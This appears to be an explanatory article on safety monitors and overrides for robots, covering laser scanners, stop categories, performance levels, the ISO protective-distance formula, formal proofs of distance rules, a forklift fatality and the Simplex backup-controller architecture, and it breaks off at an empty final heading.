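# Simple safety monitors for complex robots: how override systems work and where they fail

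## Safety monitors, overrides and safe states

A safety monitor is a simple device or program that watches a robot, or the space around it, and takes control away from the robot's normal software, the primary controller, when someone could get hurt. Engineers add a monitor when the primary controller is too complex for anyone to prove safe. Any action that takes control away from the primary controller is called an override. Factories have used safety monitors for decades, mostly to stop machines that are bolted to the floor. Monitors are harder to apply to robots that walk, balance and learn their movements from data.

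A humanoid robot is carrying a plastic bin down a warehouse aisle when a person steps out from between two racks. The primary controller may have detected the person in its camera images and begun to slow down, but it may also have mistaken the person for part of the rack, and no one can rule that out in advance. The robot therefore has a second system, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever is in front and is wired to a small separate computer. If anything comes closer than a set distance, that computer orders a halt, regardless of the primary controller's commands. This halt is the override. Once the robot is standing still and upright with the bin in hand, it is in a safe state, a condition it can reach and hold without harming anyone.

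The scene is somewhat ahead of current practice. *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (Automation World, 2025) reports that Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, had moved more than 300,000 orders for the logistics firm GXO by mid-2025. Digit did this inside defined work zones. Whether such a robot can share an open aisle with people depends largely on the second system.

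### The layers of a modern robot

Agility Robotics' *Agility and AI* describes Digit's software as three layers that run at different speeds. The slowest identifies the task and plans its steps. The middle layer turns each step into movement, such as gripping a particular bin. The fastest keeps the robot balanced. Figure, a competing humanoid maker, divides the work similarly and publishes some of its rates. In Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the middle layer is a learned policy, a neural network that converts camera images and touch readings into target joint positions 200 times a second (200 Hz). The joint control beneath it runs at 1,000 Hz. VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, a secondary summary of the company's earlier system, gives 7 to 9 Hz for the task planner on top. Rates vary between makers. For example, the policy in Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models Atlas Find New Footing*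 commands the whole Atlas humanoid at 30 Hz.

The safety controller sits beside this stack and is usually built around a safety PLC, a certified industrial computer that runs only the safety functions. In the aisle, the safety PLC reads the scanner and orders the halt. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, 2026) describes a work cell built around a small humanoid, the Unitree G1, and reports a measured safety PLC cycle of 15 to 40 milliseconds. A joint controller at 1,000 Hz issues 15 to 40 commands during each cycle, so a safety PLC of this kind cannot check every motor command. It can check quantities that change more slowly, such as the distance to a person or the robot's walking speed. A monitor that checks every command has to run as fast as the robot's own control loop. In practice that often means running on the robot's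 own computer, which makes the monitor less independent.

The primary controller is hard to verify directly, partly because it has so many possible inputs. The number of possible greyscale images of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, is greater than a one followed by 24,000 zeros, and Figure's policy reads several cameras as well as touch and joint sensors. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A mathematical proof would need a written statement of the correct behaviour for every input, and nobody has a formula for whether an image contains a person.

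Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, add three less obvious obstacles. Neural networks make mistakes when the world differs from their training data. Deliberate changes to an input, too small for a human to notice, can produce a wrong output with high confidence. A correct answer may also arrive late, because graphics processors are designed for average speed rather than worst-case speed. Methods exist for proving particular properties of a network, but Nesti and colleagues set them aside and treat every AI component as untrustworthy by definition. That seems prudent for a product that keeps changing. Agility Robotics, for example, hopes to send new skills to working robots over the air, and each update would need a new check.

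Engineers used to be able to read joint-control code line by line. Figure says that a network of 10 million parameters has now replaced 109,504 lines of its hand-written C++. Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes Digit's balance controller as a network of fewer than one million parameters that learned entirely in simulation. The company calls it an "always on" safety layer. It may well prevent falls, but because it is a learned component without a published failure rate, it belongs with the primary controller rather than the monitor. Demonstrations are not enough for a safety argument, which needs error rates and a count of attempts. Figure filmed its robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that the company gave neither.

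### Stopping, switching and modifying

A monitor can stop the robot, switch it to another controller or modify its commands. Stopping is the simplest of these because the monitor doesn't need information about the robot's task. But it does require brakes or a power cut that work every time, a known stopping distance, and a robot that is harmless once it has stopped. ISO 10218-1, the current standard for industrial robots, lists the emergency stop and the protective stop separately (ISO, 2025). A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a button, whereas a safeguard such as the scanner triggers a protective stop automatically.

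The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into categories by what happens to the power. The descriptions of robot motion below follow the *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms.

| Stop category | Power | Motion | Robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off at once | Each joint brakes as hard as it can, and the robot may leave its programmed path | An arm exceeds its speed limit and its brakes clamp |
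| 1 | On until the robot has stopped, then off | The robot slows along its programmed path | A wheeled robot brakes smoothly for a person, then its motors lose power |
| 2 | On throughout | The robot slows under control and holds its position | An arm holds a bin still while a worker labels it, then carries on |

Category 0 is the dangerous stop for the humanoid in the aisle, because a walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. This is why Digit has a category 1 stop. Ding and colleagues tentatively place their robot's halt in category 1 as well, but the robot keeps balancing during the halt, so category 2 fits better if the power is never cut. Other machines also need more than a power cut to reach a safe state. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to pull over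 to the roadside.

Where an immediate stop is unsafe, the monitor can switch the robot to a backup controller, which is a simple, trusted program. In the aisle, this might be a basic stepping routine that puts the raised foot down and brings the robot to a stand. Under the switching rule in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), a safe command from the primary controller passes through unaltered, and the backup's command replaces an unsafe one. Choosing when to switch is hard because every backup controller has a recoverable region, the set of robot states from which it can still keep the robot safe. If the humanoid is already leaning too far, even a flawless stepping routine cannot keep it from falling. Engineers therefore need to know where the region ends, and the monitor has to switch before the robot gets there, with some margin. Engineers usually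 verify the backup in advance, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs that need no verified backup, because the system computes the backup's path ahead of time while it runs and can always revert to the latest path it found safe.

Modifying a command is the least disruptive override, but it requires the most knowledge of the robot. The primary controller stays in charge, and the monitor changes its commands only as much as safety requires. For example, it might reduce a commanded walking speed from 1.2 to 0.4 metres per second because someone is near. To do this, the monitor needs a model of how the robot responds to commands that is accurate enough to separate safe commands from unsafe ones, and it must finish the calculation before the next command is due. There must also be at least one safe command to choose. Once the robot is toppling there may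 be none, and a monitor that can only adjust commands then cannot make the robot safe.

### Reliability and reaction time

A safety function is one whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury, such as halting when a person comes within two metres. Keeping a bin level is a safety function only if spilling its contents could injure someone, as with acid. A safety function includes every part from the sensor through the logic to the brakes. The failure rates of these parts add up, so an excellent scanner cannot make up for poor brakes.

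The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level (PL), from a to e, according to how rarely they may fail dangerously, meaning that they cannot act when someone needs them. According to the IFA (2017), the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety, designers find the level a hazard requires by asking whether the injury would be permanent, whether people are in the danger zone often (more than once every fifteen minutes is one yardstick) or for long periods, and whether a person could still get out of the way. A heavy humanoid in a busy aisle poses a high risk on at least the first two criteria.

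Robot makers most often quote the top two grades, and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the bands:

- PL d allows from 10⁻⁷ up to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one in every 1 to 10 million hours.
- PL e allows from 10⁻⁸ up to 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in every 10 to 100 million hours.

At the weak end of PL d, a single robot running day and night would have one dangerous failure in about 114 years. A fleet of 1,000 such robots would have nearly nine a year. Each failure would injure someone only if a person stepped in front of the robot before a self-test or a technician found the fault. Even so, PL d may sound excessive for one machine but is less so for a product sold in large numbers. Universal Robots has PL d certification for all the safety functions on its arms.

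These rates cover only equipment failures. They exclude missed detections by working equipment, such as when a scanner sweeps a single plane at shin height and a person leans across above it. The opposite error is a false activation, such as a halt for a loose sheet of plastic wrap. Making a monitor more sensitive usually reduces missed detections but increases false activations. False activations waste time, and on a balancing robot they can also be dangerous, since Ding and colleagues warn that too abrupt a halt can itself cause a fall. Needless stops also give workers a reason to bypass the monitor, and the IFA counts defeating safeguards among the misuses that a designer must foresee.

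Some bypasses are legitimate. Muting is the deliberate, temporary suspension of a safety function. For example, a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) may be muted while a robot carries a pallet through it. The curtain protects nobody while it is muted, so the conditions that start and end the muting matter as much as the curtain itself.

Reaction time is the delay from the appearance of a hazard to the start of the override. A rare breakdown is available for the Siemens cell, partly measured and partly taken from data sheets and settings. The light curtain takes 11 milliseconds, the input module 4 to 10, the safety PLC 15 to 40, the wireless link 30 to 39 and the robot's receiving software 5 to 20, for a total of 65 to 120 milliseconds. The robot then takes another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a balanced stand. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds.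 In that time a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed assumed in the standard for placing safeguards, covers nearly 1.8 metres. Their total appears to assume that the wireless message gets through. If it does not, the system may wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as dead, which raises the worst case to almost 1.3 seconds and about 2 metres. In both cases most of the delay is the time the robot takes to reach a balanced stand, so a faster sensor would barely shorten it.

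### The bargain behind the design

Engineers use these mechanisms so that the safety argument can rest on a part small enough to examine thoroughly, instead of on a proof that the primary controller is safe. *Certified Control* (2021) calls that part a trusted base and requires that the monitor be properly isolated from the rest of the system and that its check be sufficient to ensure safety. For a robot working among people, these two requirements become four conditions.

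1. The monitor detects the hazard, including the person who is crouching to tie a shoe.
2. It acts in time, counting the delay in the robot's body as well as the delay in the electronics.
3. A safe action is available from whatever state the robot is in, mid-stride included.
4. The system under watch cannot disable the monitor, by a fault or by a command.

Every override system has to meet all four requirements, whether it guards a factory arm, an aircraft or a car, and strength in one does not offset weakness in another. For example, a PL e stop does not prevent a collision if it begins half a second too late.

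The fourth condition is easy to underrate, because a monitor that looks separate on a diagram can share a power supply with the primary controller. A fault that disables both together is a common cause failure, such as a crash of the one computer that runs them. The standard applies the term more narrowly, to a fault that disables both redundant channels inside a safety function. The IFA describes a points system for countermeasures against such faults, in which a design must earn at least 65 of 100 points. Nesti and colleagues run their safety monitor and backup controller on the same chip as the neural network, but separate them from it with a hypervisor, a small program that divides the processor into isolated compartments. This guards against a crash or a break-in on the network's side, but not against the chip losing power.

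The Siemens humanoid has a more serious problem. Its light curtain and safety PLC are outside the robot and built from certified parts, but the software that receives the stop command runs on the same uncertified onboard computer as the balancing controller. That controller then has to carry out the stop, because nothing else on the robot can keep it upright. The third and fourth conditions conflict here, since the only safe action available depends on the component the monitor is meant to override.

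## A laser scanner that stops a robot before contact

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor avoids the conflict in the Siemens cell. It cannot fall over, so its brakes can hold it in a safe state without help from the primary controller. This makes the arm the simplest case of an override that works. The usual method is speed and separation monitoring, which NIST, the American standards institute, describes as preventing contact between a moving robot and a person by limiting the robot's speed and keeping an adequate distance between them.

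The detailed rules come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO added the specification's content to ISO 10218-2 in February 2025, and the European Union recognised the new edition as a harmonised standard in September 2026. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal safety requirements the standard covers.

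### From the scanner to the brakes

A safety laser scanner sweeps pulses of light across a flat, fan-shaped area, usually a little above the floor, and measures how long they take to return. An engineer draws a boundary on this area, and the space inside it is the protective field. At each angle, the scanner compares the distance it measures with the stored distance to the boundary. Any large enough object inside the field triggers a stop, whether it is a leg or a trolley, because the scanner does not recognise people.

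Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ series* describes a commercial scanner with a 270-degree field of view. Depending on the setting, the smallest object it can detect is 30 to 150 millimetres across, provided the object reflects at least 1.8% of the light and moves no faster than 1.6 metres per second. The response time ranges from 60 milliseconds with two scans to 480 milliseconds with sixteen, or 30 milliseconds per scan. Rockwell Automation's scanners offer the same choice of 2 to 16 scans. Using more scans makes a drifting scrap of plastic less likely to cause a false activation, but the scanner also takes longer to react to a person's leg.

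While the field is clear, the scanner keeps a voltage on two separate wires to the safety controller, often a safety PLC. When something enters the field, the scanner switches both wires off. The controller then triggers a protective stop, and the motors and brakes bring the arm to rest. A cut cable or a dead scanner also removes the voltage, so the robot stops in those cases too. At regular intervals, the scanner switches each wire off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly to stop the robot, to check that it can still turn the voltage off.

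Many installations put a warning field around the protective field so that the robot slows down before it has to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where the permitted speed rises linearly from zero at the edge of the protective field to normal speed at the edge of the warning field. If those edges are 1.9 and 3.9 metres from the robot, it slows to half speed when a person is 2.9 metres away. Vehicles need fields that change as they drive, because a fast vehicle takes longer to stop. *Safety Beyond Limits*, a brochure from the German scanner maker SICK, advertises up to 128 fields on one device, which an engineer can match to particular speeds, loads or curves.

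### The protective distance

The engineer still has to decide how large the protective field should be. The formula in ISO/TS 15066 adds up everything that can bring the person and the robot closer together before the robot stands still. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it as:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The result, S_p, is the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. The table shows the calculation for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1.0 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and needs another 0.5 seconds to brake.

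| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.2 s + 0.5 s) | 1.12 m |
| S_r | The robot's movement during the reaction time | 1.0 m/s × 0.2 s | 0.20 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while braking | Stopping distance | 0.25 m |
| C | Intrusion: how far a body part can reach into the field before the sensor detects it | Allowance | 0.20 m |
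| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot | Allowance | 0.10 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.87 m |

The person's own walking accounts for more than half of the total. The formula assumes that the person and the robot are always moving straight towards each other. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, the standard walking speed applies when the system does not measure the person's speed.

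Each further 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the protective distance, because the person covers 0.16 metres in that time and the robot, which has not yet begun to brake, covers 0.10. With four scans, Keyence's device uses 120 of the 200 milliseconds in the example, which leaves 80 for the safety controller and the robot. If a technician raises the number to sixteen to reduce false activations, the reaction time grows by 0.36 seconds and the protective distance by 0.94 metres, to 2.81 metres. That is close to the 3-metre limit of the protective field on the nanoScan3, the smallest safety scanner that SICK makes. The floor area grows with the square of the distance. A circle with a radius of 1.87 metres covers 11 square metres, and an extra tenth of a second increases this by 30%.

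Slowing the robot shortens the protective distance. ISO 10218-2 requires a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 0.25 metres per second. If the arm in the example brakes just as hard from that speed, it stops in about an eighth of a second and the protective distance falls to 0.89 metres. A warning field that slows the arm early enough can therefore let people work much closer to it without triggering a stop.

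The formula gives a reliable distance only if its inputs are realistic. For the UR10e, an arm from Universal Robots, *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of just 0.236 metres with the arm moving at 5 metres per second. The survey openly leaves out the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty about the person's position, because both depend on the sensor. But its reaction time of 4 milliseconds, two cycles of the arm's control loop, also leaves out the time a sensor needs to detect a person. Keyence's scanner on its fastest setting would add almost 0.40 metres. The braking figures are also hard to take literally, since stopping from 5 metres per second within the stated 50 millimetres would require a deceleration of about 25 times gravity. They make more sense as limits that an engineer sets. ISO lists stopping time limiting and stopping distance limiting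 among the safety functions for industrial robots, and an arm with such a limit has to keep its speed low enough to stop within it.

An installed system needs a physical test as well as a calculation. In COVR's protocol *Test Robot Arm for Maintaining a Safe Distance to Humans* (2021), the tester measures the distance left between the robot and an obstacle after a full stop, and compares it with the distance required by the risk assessment. The tester reports a separate result for each test, because the distance can vary with the obstacle, the arm and the sensor.

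### Limiting the force of a contact

The main alternative, power and force limiting, permits mild contact. The robot does not need to detect where the person is. It moves slowly enough, and stops soon enough after touching something, to keep the contact below set limits. According to Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction*, the data behind these limits are meant to help avoid pain or discomfort, which is a stricter aim than avoiding injury.

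IBF Solutions calls a contact transient when the robot pushes a body part that can move away, such as an upper arm, and quasi-static when it clamps a body part, such as a hand, against something solid. ISO 10218-2 also sets separate limits for force and pressure. Force usually matters more when a broad, padded surface hits someone, and pressure when the surface is sharp. A robot arm that is harmless with an empty gripper can therefore exceed the limits once it picks up a piece of sheet metal.

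Contact limits suit light arms because a heavier machine produces more force at the same speed. In a simple model, a clamped body part behaves like a spring that absorbs all of the robot's kinetic energy, so the peak force is proportional to the speed multiplied by the square root of the moving mass. A machine 40 times as heavy as a light arm must therefore move 6.3 times more slowly to produce the same force. If the arm may touch someone at 0.5 metres per second, the heavy machine may do so at only 0.08 metres per second, which is too slow for most work. The difference is smaller when the person is free to move away, but few engineers would want to rely on that near a wall. ISO 10218-1 now makes some allowance for very weak machines by putting robots that pose no significant hazard in a separate class, with reduced requirements for their control systems.

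Force limiting can make even a light arm slower than it needs to be. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that engineers typically set one constant speed based on the worst possible collision at that workplace, so the robot moves at that speed even when nobody is near. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) avoids this by combining force limiting with distance monitoring. Its system tracks keypoints on the person's body and on the robot and measures the distances between them. In one demonstration, the robot slowed at 1.58 metres to a speed calculated from the contact limits, and stopped when the person's head came within 0.85 metres. Keypoints let the system treat sensitive body parts differently from others, as it did here with the head. However, the safety function then depends on finding a head in sensor data, which is much harder than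 checking whether anything has crossed a line.

### Proving the distance rule

The protective distance is calculated as if the robot and the person were approaching each other in a straight line. A real robot may turn or speed up between measurements, and a person may change direction at any moment. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) examines whether a distance rule still holds under such conditions. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues modeled a wheeled robot's control program and physical motion together mathematically, and proved properties of the model with KeYmaera, a program that checks each step of a proof.

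They first had to define safety. Nobody can guarantee that a robot will never touch a person, because a person can always walk into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore use passive safety, which means that the robot is at rest if contact occurs. In their model the robot has three options in each control cycle. It can brake, stay where it is if it has already stopped, or accelerate along a new curve. It may accelerate only if its distance to every obstacle is greater than:

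v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1) · (A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

Here v is the robot's current speed, b its minimum braking power, A its maximum acceleration, V the highest speed of any obstacle and ε (epsilon) the longest delay before the next control decision. The robot's own braking distance is v²/(2b), and V·v/b is how far an obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The last part covers the delay, when the robot may be speeding up, so it travels further and then needs extra distance to lose the speed it gained.

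This is very nearly the ISO formula. If the robot holds its speed during the delay, A is zero and the condition reduces to the first three terms in the table. With the example's numbers and a braking power of 2 metres per second squared, these terms add up to 1.57 metres, and the 0.30 metres for intrusion and position uncertainty bring the total to 1.87 metres again. If the robot may accelerate at 1 metre per second squared during the delay, the total rises to 2.16 metres. An engineer who enters the robot's current speed into the ISO formula, when the robot may speed up before the next check, therefore makes the protective field 0.29 metres too small.

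The proof works by induction, starting from a robot at rest, which is passively safe by definition. It then shows that if the robot has enough room to brake at the start of a control cycle, it still has enough at the end, whichever of the three options it chose and wherever the obstacle went. The curved paths are hard to calculate exactly, so the proof shows only that the robot stays within a square around its last position, and that this square is small enough. The parameters are left as symbols and the result holds for all their values, so the same proof covers a robot with better brakes or a slower computer once the new values are filled in.

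The proof does not depend on how the robot chooses its route. Mitsch and colleagues note that other planning methods are compatible with their results if something checks each decision against the distance condition while the robot runs. The primary controller can therefore be a learned network. It can propose any movement, and the proof still covers the robot as long as a small monitor replaces unsafe proposals with braking.

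Passive safety is a modest guarantee, since a robot that stops in front of a forklift satisfies it even if the forklift can no longer avoid a collision. Passive friendly safety is stricter because it also requires the robot to leave obstacles enough room to stop. This adds two terms to the distance condition, V²/(2b_o) + τ·V, where b_o is the obstacle's minimum braking power and τ (tau) its longest reaction time. For a forklift that travels at 1.6 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, they add 1.44 metres, almost doubling the 1.57 metres required for passive safety. The robot also needs to know the obstacles' minimum braking power, in addition to the speed limit that passive safety already requires.

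A robot that never moves is passively safe too, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that theirs can still reach waypoints and get through intersections. Other versions of the proofs allow for bounded errors in the sensors and the motors. Even so, the guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The robot can always brake with at least the power b, whatever the floor is like.
- The control program never takes longer than ε to reach its next decision.
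- No obstacle moves faster than V.
- The monitor knows about every obstacle that matters.

A person can break the third assumption by running. Someone moving at 3 metres per second instead of 1.6 covers an extra 0.98 metres during the 0.7 seconds in the example, and could reach the robot while it is still moving. For other kinds of robot, the braking assumption is a bigger problem. The model describes wheeled vehicles that can brake at any moment, but a walking robot cannot brake in mid-step.

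### Checking the model while the robot runs

Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of this kind cannot show whether the model is realistic. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex method addresses part of this problem by checking during operation whether the robot still behaves like the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies related methods to self-driving cars, explains how this works. Before the robot goes into service, a proof establishes that every state the model can reach from a safe start is also safe. On the running robot, a monitor takes measurements before and after a step and checks whether the model could have produced the second set from the first. If so, the proof applies to the new state. Otherwise, the proof no longer applies, and a fallback such as full braking takes over.

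Suppose the robot in the example is moving at 1.0 metre per second and begins to brake. The model assumes that it slows by at least 2 metres per second squared, so after 0.2 seconds its speed should be no more than 0.6 metres per second. A measurement of 0.8 means the brakes are worn or the floor is wet. Similarly, a person who has moved 0.5 metres in that time must be running, since the model allows only 0.32. In both cases the monitor detects the problem before anyone is harmed, though with less room left than the proof assumed.

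The hard reasoning is done in advance, so the robot only has to put measured values into a formula and check whether it holds. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) stresses that a tool derives this formula from the verified model, with a proof that the derivation is correct, so no programmer has to translate the model by hand. The monitor checks the robot's physical behaviour as well as its controller's decisions.

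These two checks differ in what they can prevent. The monitor can catch a bad decision before it reaches the motors, but it can catch a departure from the physical model only after it has begun. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), which extends ModelPlex to robots with imperfect sensors, shows that the monitor detects such a departure at the earliest possible point, and that the robot could have recovered if the fallback had acted when the departure began. This result holds only within the model. If a wet floor caused the departure, the fallback has to brake on the same wet floor. ModelPlex also cannot detect a person whom the sensors have missed altogether, because the check passes when the person appears in neither set of measurements.

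### What the scanner does not cover

Most of the practical weaknesses of a laser scanner come from this last assumption, that the monitor detects everyone it needs to. A pallet can hide a person until they are well inside the protective distance, which is too late for the robot to stop, however fast the electronics are. Camera systems have a similar problem, and *Safe physical HRI* warns that an occlusion can make its system misjudge where a body part is. Mitsch and colleagues define passive orientation safety for robots that see only part of their surroundings. Under this definition, the robot is not responsible for a collision with an obstacle it could not see, provided that it stayed within the area it had observed. This division of responsibility is reasonable between vehicles on a road but less satisfactory in a factory, where a scanner with a 270-degree view leaves a quarter of the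 circle unwatched and a person standing there may not know it. A second scanner on the opposite corner usually covers the gap.

The intrusion allowance has to cover a person leaning over the scan plane. The 0.20 metres in the example would be too little for a plane near the floor, since most adults can reach several times as far. An allowance of 0.85 metres raises the protective distance to 2.52 metres. A larger allowance does not help when a person carries a load such as a ladder at shoulder height, because the load may reach the robot well before the person's legs reach the field.

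The protective distance also depends on what the robot is carrying. A long pipe in the gripper sticks out beyond the arm, so the engineer has to measure the distance from the end of the pipe. A heavy load lengthens the stop. If it doubles the moving mass and the brakes stay the same, the arm in the example needs 1.0 second and 0.5 metres to stop instead of 0.5 seconds and 0.25 metres. The protective distance rises from 1.87 to 2.92 metres, so a field sized for the empty gripper is more than a metre too short.

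People already inside the guarded area are harder to protect than people approaching it. If the scanner covers only the entrance, someone who has walked through and is standing next to the robot no longer interrupts the field, and the robot may start again. The standard remedy is a restart interlock, which keeps the machine still until someone presses a reset button from a place where they can see the whole area. SICK's operating manual *nanoScan3 Pro I/O* (2024) has sections on preventing unprotected areas and on the restart interlock, and warns that the scanner cannot offer the expected protection if the customer integrates it incorrectly.

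A death in December 2015 shows how these gaps can combine. Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes the death of a 45-year-old dock coordinator at a water bottling plant where driverless forklifts moved the pallets. Each forklift had safety sensors that stopped it and sounded an alarm when something was in its path. Long strips of plastic often tore off the pallet wrapping, stuck to the forks and set off the sensors. According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, and the vehicle would then need a manual reset. Otherwise, it resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

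The investigators believe that the man bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic, without pressing the emergency stop. He was probably outside the area the sensors covered. Once the plastic was gone, the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle. The account is preliminary and nobody saw the accident begin, but if it is right, the safeguard worked as intended, detecting an obstacle, stopping the forklift and releasing it when the path was clear. The sensors guarded only the direction of travel and did not protect him from the forks coming down. Passive safety would not have helped either, because Mitsch and colleagues model a robot that drives on a plane and has no forks.

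The investigators recommended training, refresher courses and spot checks. Schoonover and colleagues (2019), in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, added that employers should write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures. These measures all rely on workers remembering a rule every time the alarm sounds, though it sounded often and usually because of a piece of rubbish. A restart interlock after every protective stop would probably have kept the forks up until someone pressed reset. It is hard to tell how common such accidents are because, according to Schoonover and colleagues, injury records in the United States had no standard code for robots.

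With an interlock of that kind, someone has to walk to the reset button every time a strip of plastic stops the robot. Lost output is the main complaint about speed and separation monitoring, and much of the recent research tries to reduce it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposes tracking where people stand in a cell over time and using the results to redraw the fields. This could remove many needless stops, but the records show where people usually go, and a protective field must also cover someone who goes elsewhere. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes a monitor that distinguishes people from machines, so that a passing transport vehicle does not stop the robot. A few newer designs go further and mute the scanner while external cameras detect nobody nearby. Each of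 these methods saves time by making the monitor depend on more information, and a mistake in that information can leave a person unprotected.

Amir Sharif, whose company 3Laws works on robot safety, argues in *Rethinking robotic safety* (2026) that fixed worst-case zones belong to an era of fenced cells and that safety boundaries should grow and shrink as the robot and the people move. He has a commercial interest in the idea, and ISO/TS 15066 leaves more room for it than he suggests. The standard's protective separation distance is a value for a given moment, and an engineer may recalculate it continuously from measured speeds. However, those measurements then become part of the safety function. A scanner that assumes people walk at 1.6 metres per second does not have to measure their speed, but a system that shrinks the field because a person seems to be standing still must be correct about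 that, and must detect within a fraction of a second when the person starts to move.

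## The Simplex architecture: switching to a verified backup controller

A robot arm is safe once its brakes are on, but a drone crashes if its motors stop in mid-air, so its monitor has to switch to a backup controller instead. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to Nesti and colleagues, its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while a machine was running. Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* sets out the general principle that a complex program may do the work as long as a simple one can always take over.

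### Primary controller, backup controller and decision module

Simplex adds a backup controller and a decision module to the primary controller. The decision module is the safety monitor. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The primary controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module works out whether the backup controller could still keep the machine safe if the primary controller stayed in charge until the next check.
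4. If so, the primary controller's command goes to the motors. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

Engineers verify the decision module and the backup controller before the machine goes into service, but not the primary controller.

The decision module must check that the backup controller can still keep the machine safe, as well as that the machine is safe now. *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, gives the example of a rover whose backup controller brakes. From its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover needs 0.20 metres to stop. If it is heading at top speed towards a wall 0.15 metres away, braking can no longer prevent a collision. The recoverable region of this backup controller is the set of states in which the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. The distance condition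 that Mitsch and colleagues proved for ground robots defines a region of the same kind.

### Certifying the recoverable region

A balancing machine has no braking formula, so engineers often use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state, somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. The number is zero at the target state, such as standing upright, and positive everywhere else. Suppose engineers can show that the backup controller makes the number fall whenever it is between zero and some limit. A machine that starts below the limit then stays below it and moves towards the target. If all the states below the limit are also safe, they form a certified part of the recoverable region.

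A small example shows how this works:

x′ = 2x + u, with u between −1 and 1

Here x is how far the machine is from balance, x′ is how fast x is changing, and u is the control effort. Without control, the machine tips faster the further it has already tipped, like a broom balanced on a hand. The backup controller pushes against the tilt at full strength, so when x is positive, u = −1 and x′ = 2x − 1. This moves the machine back toward balance only if x is below 0.5. At 0.5 the push holds the machine where it is, and beyond that the machine falls. In the other direction, the limit is −0.5.

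The Lyapunov function V = x² confirms this, because its rate of change, 2|x|·(2|x| − 1), is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 0.5. The recoverable region is therefore every state with |x| < 0.5. A better backup controller could not enlarge this region, because the motor's strength sets the limit.

### How delay shrinks the working space

If the decision module waited until x reached 0.5, it would switch too late. In the worst case, the primary controller starts pushing outwards at full strength immediately after a check. If the state at that check was x₀, then T seconds later it is:

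x(T) = e^(2T)·(x₀ + 0.5) − 0.5

This stays below 0.5 only if x₀ is below e^(−2T) − 0.5, so the decision module has to switch at that value.

| Time between checks | Switch when x reaches | Share of the recoverable region left to the primary controller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.405 | 81% |
| 0.1 s | 0.319 | 64% |
| 0.2 s | 0.170 | 34% |
| 0.35 s | No safe value | None |

Other delays have the same effect. If the sensor reading is 0.05 seconds old and the next check is 0.05 seconds away, the threshold is again 0.319. Latency therefore shrinks the space where the primary controller may operate. An engineer can compensate for a slow laser scanner with a larger protective field, but in this example a delay of 0.35 seconds leaves the primary controller no space to operate.

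The decision module can allow more commands if it checks the proposed command instead of assuming the worst one. With checks every 0.05 seconds and x at 0.45, a command of zero would bring x to 0.497 by the next check, which is still recoverable. A command of +0.5 would bring it to 0.524, so the decision module has to override it. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires this kind of prediction. They left it out of their pendulum experiment because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was much smaller than the real one. The omission caused no problems in their tests, but they advise designers to take the risk into account.

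### Handing control back

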